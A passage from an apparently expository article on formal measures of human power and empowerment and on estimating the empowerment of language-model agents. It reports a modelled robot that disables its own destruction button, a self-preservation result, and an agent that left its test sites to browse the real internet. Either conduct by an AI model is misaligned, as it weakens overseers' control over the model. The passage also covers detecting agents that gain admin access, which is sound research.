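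log₂ of the sum over goals of C(g)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. A free choice between two certain outcomes then gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

The formula sums over goals instead of averaging, so it needs a list of goals but no probabilities for them. Unlike empowerment, this measure can fall when a person gets more options. Suppose each of k options achieves a different goal, and a person picks the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Power is then highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, the person chooses wrongly so often that power falls to 1.5 bits, although empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6.

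They also trained a robot in a small gridworld to increase a human's power, with discount factors of 0.99. The human was behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives most of the formula from axioms, but not the form of the discounting. Other forms also satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest. They use two discount factors, while POWER has one. The first, γ_h, reduces the credit for goals that would take a person longer to reach. The second, γ_r, sets how much weight the robot gives to people's power at later times.

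One of their examples shows how γ_h affects the number of times a robot should ask for confirmation. A person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the robot must decide how many times to ask them to confirm it. If the answers disagree, they start again. For γ_h = 0.99, the formula gives a discounted chance of getting the right result of 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the robot should ask once. For γ_h = 0.9, the discounted chance falls from 0.81 with no confirmation to 0.77 with one, so the robot should obey without asking. The example assumes that the robot cares only about the person's present power.

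In the model, a robot that increases human power will usually let people pause it. Less reassuringly, it will disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this kind of measure to empowerment. If a person can reliably attain any of several goals, someone watching the outcome can usually tell which goal the person had. That is possible only if the person's actions affect the outcome, so high power in Heitzig and Potham's sense guarantees some empowerment. Empowerment doesn't guarantee high power, as the switchboard shows. Nor does an outcome from which an observer can infer the person's goal. In one example, two buttons each work 90 per cent of the time, and the outcome provides 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. If somebody swaps the wiring, the outcome still provides 0.9 bits, but the person never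 gets what they want.

They then compared the measures on 50,000 states in 1,000 random one-step environments. In only 58 per cent of the environments was the state with the most empowerment also the one whose outcomes revealed most about the person's goal. The environments had no irrelevant switches or swapped wires, either of which could make the agreement much worse.

### Language-model agents

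*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies empowerment to agents that browse websites and use software tools. Its method, EELMA, converts text records of what an agent saw and did into numerical vectors, then estimates how much each action helps predict a later state. The number of steps to that state is random and depends on γ, as in Ji and colleagues' method. The measure uses no goals and describes the agent's actual behaviour instead of the most it could do.

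Agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more discounted reward on three of the four kinds of site in a web-browsing benchmark, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Across all the sites together, the correlation was only 0.39. Song and colleagues also hid the login details for a shop's administration pages and recorded what happened when agents found them. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones (the approximation can produce negative scores). This suggests a way to notice when an agent gains access to something important without listing every such event in advance.

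Some high empowerment scores did not reflect ability. One model left the test sites in 40 per cent of its runs on the Reddit tasks and browsed the real internet, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they made up invalid commands and received varied error messages.

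The score also depends on the variety of tasks. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has zero measured empowerment there, however capable it is, because its choice carries no information. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different tasks partly to produce varied behaviour. Comparing two agents fairly would require giving both the same mix of tasks.

**A language-model agent has no single known discount factor to put into the POWER formula.** In EELMA, the evaluator chooses γ to set how far ahead to look and how to weight rewards, rather than reading it from the model. A model trained with a discount factor may not plan with it. It is also unclear what counts as one step, which could be a word fragment, a tool call or a whole conversation. The time horizon can also vary with the prompt, from a quick answer to a ten-year plan.

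The evaluator's choice of γ can affect the results. In the browsing tests, OpenAI's o3 completed about as many tasks as GPT-4o but took more steps, so it earned less discounted reward. With γ closer to 1, the gap would shrink.

We can still compute POWER for the environment such an agent works in, but we should do it for a range of discount factors and say what counts as a step. If one state has more POWER than another across the whole range, we can compare them without knowing γ. To measure the agent itself, we could give it goals sampled from a stated distribution and record how well it does within a fixed number of steps. This finite-horizon version of suboptimal POWER would replace the unknown discount factor with a step limit that other people could check.
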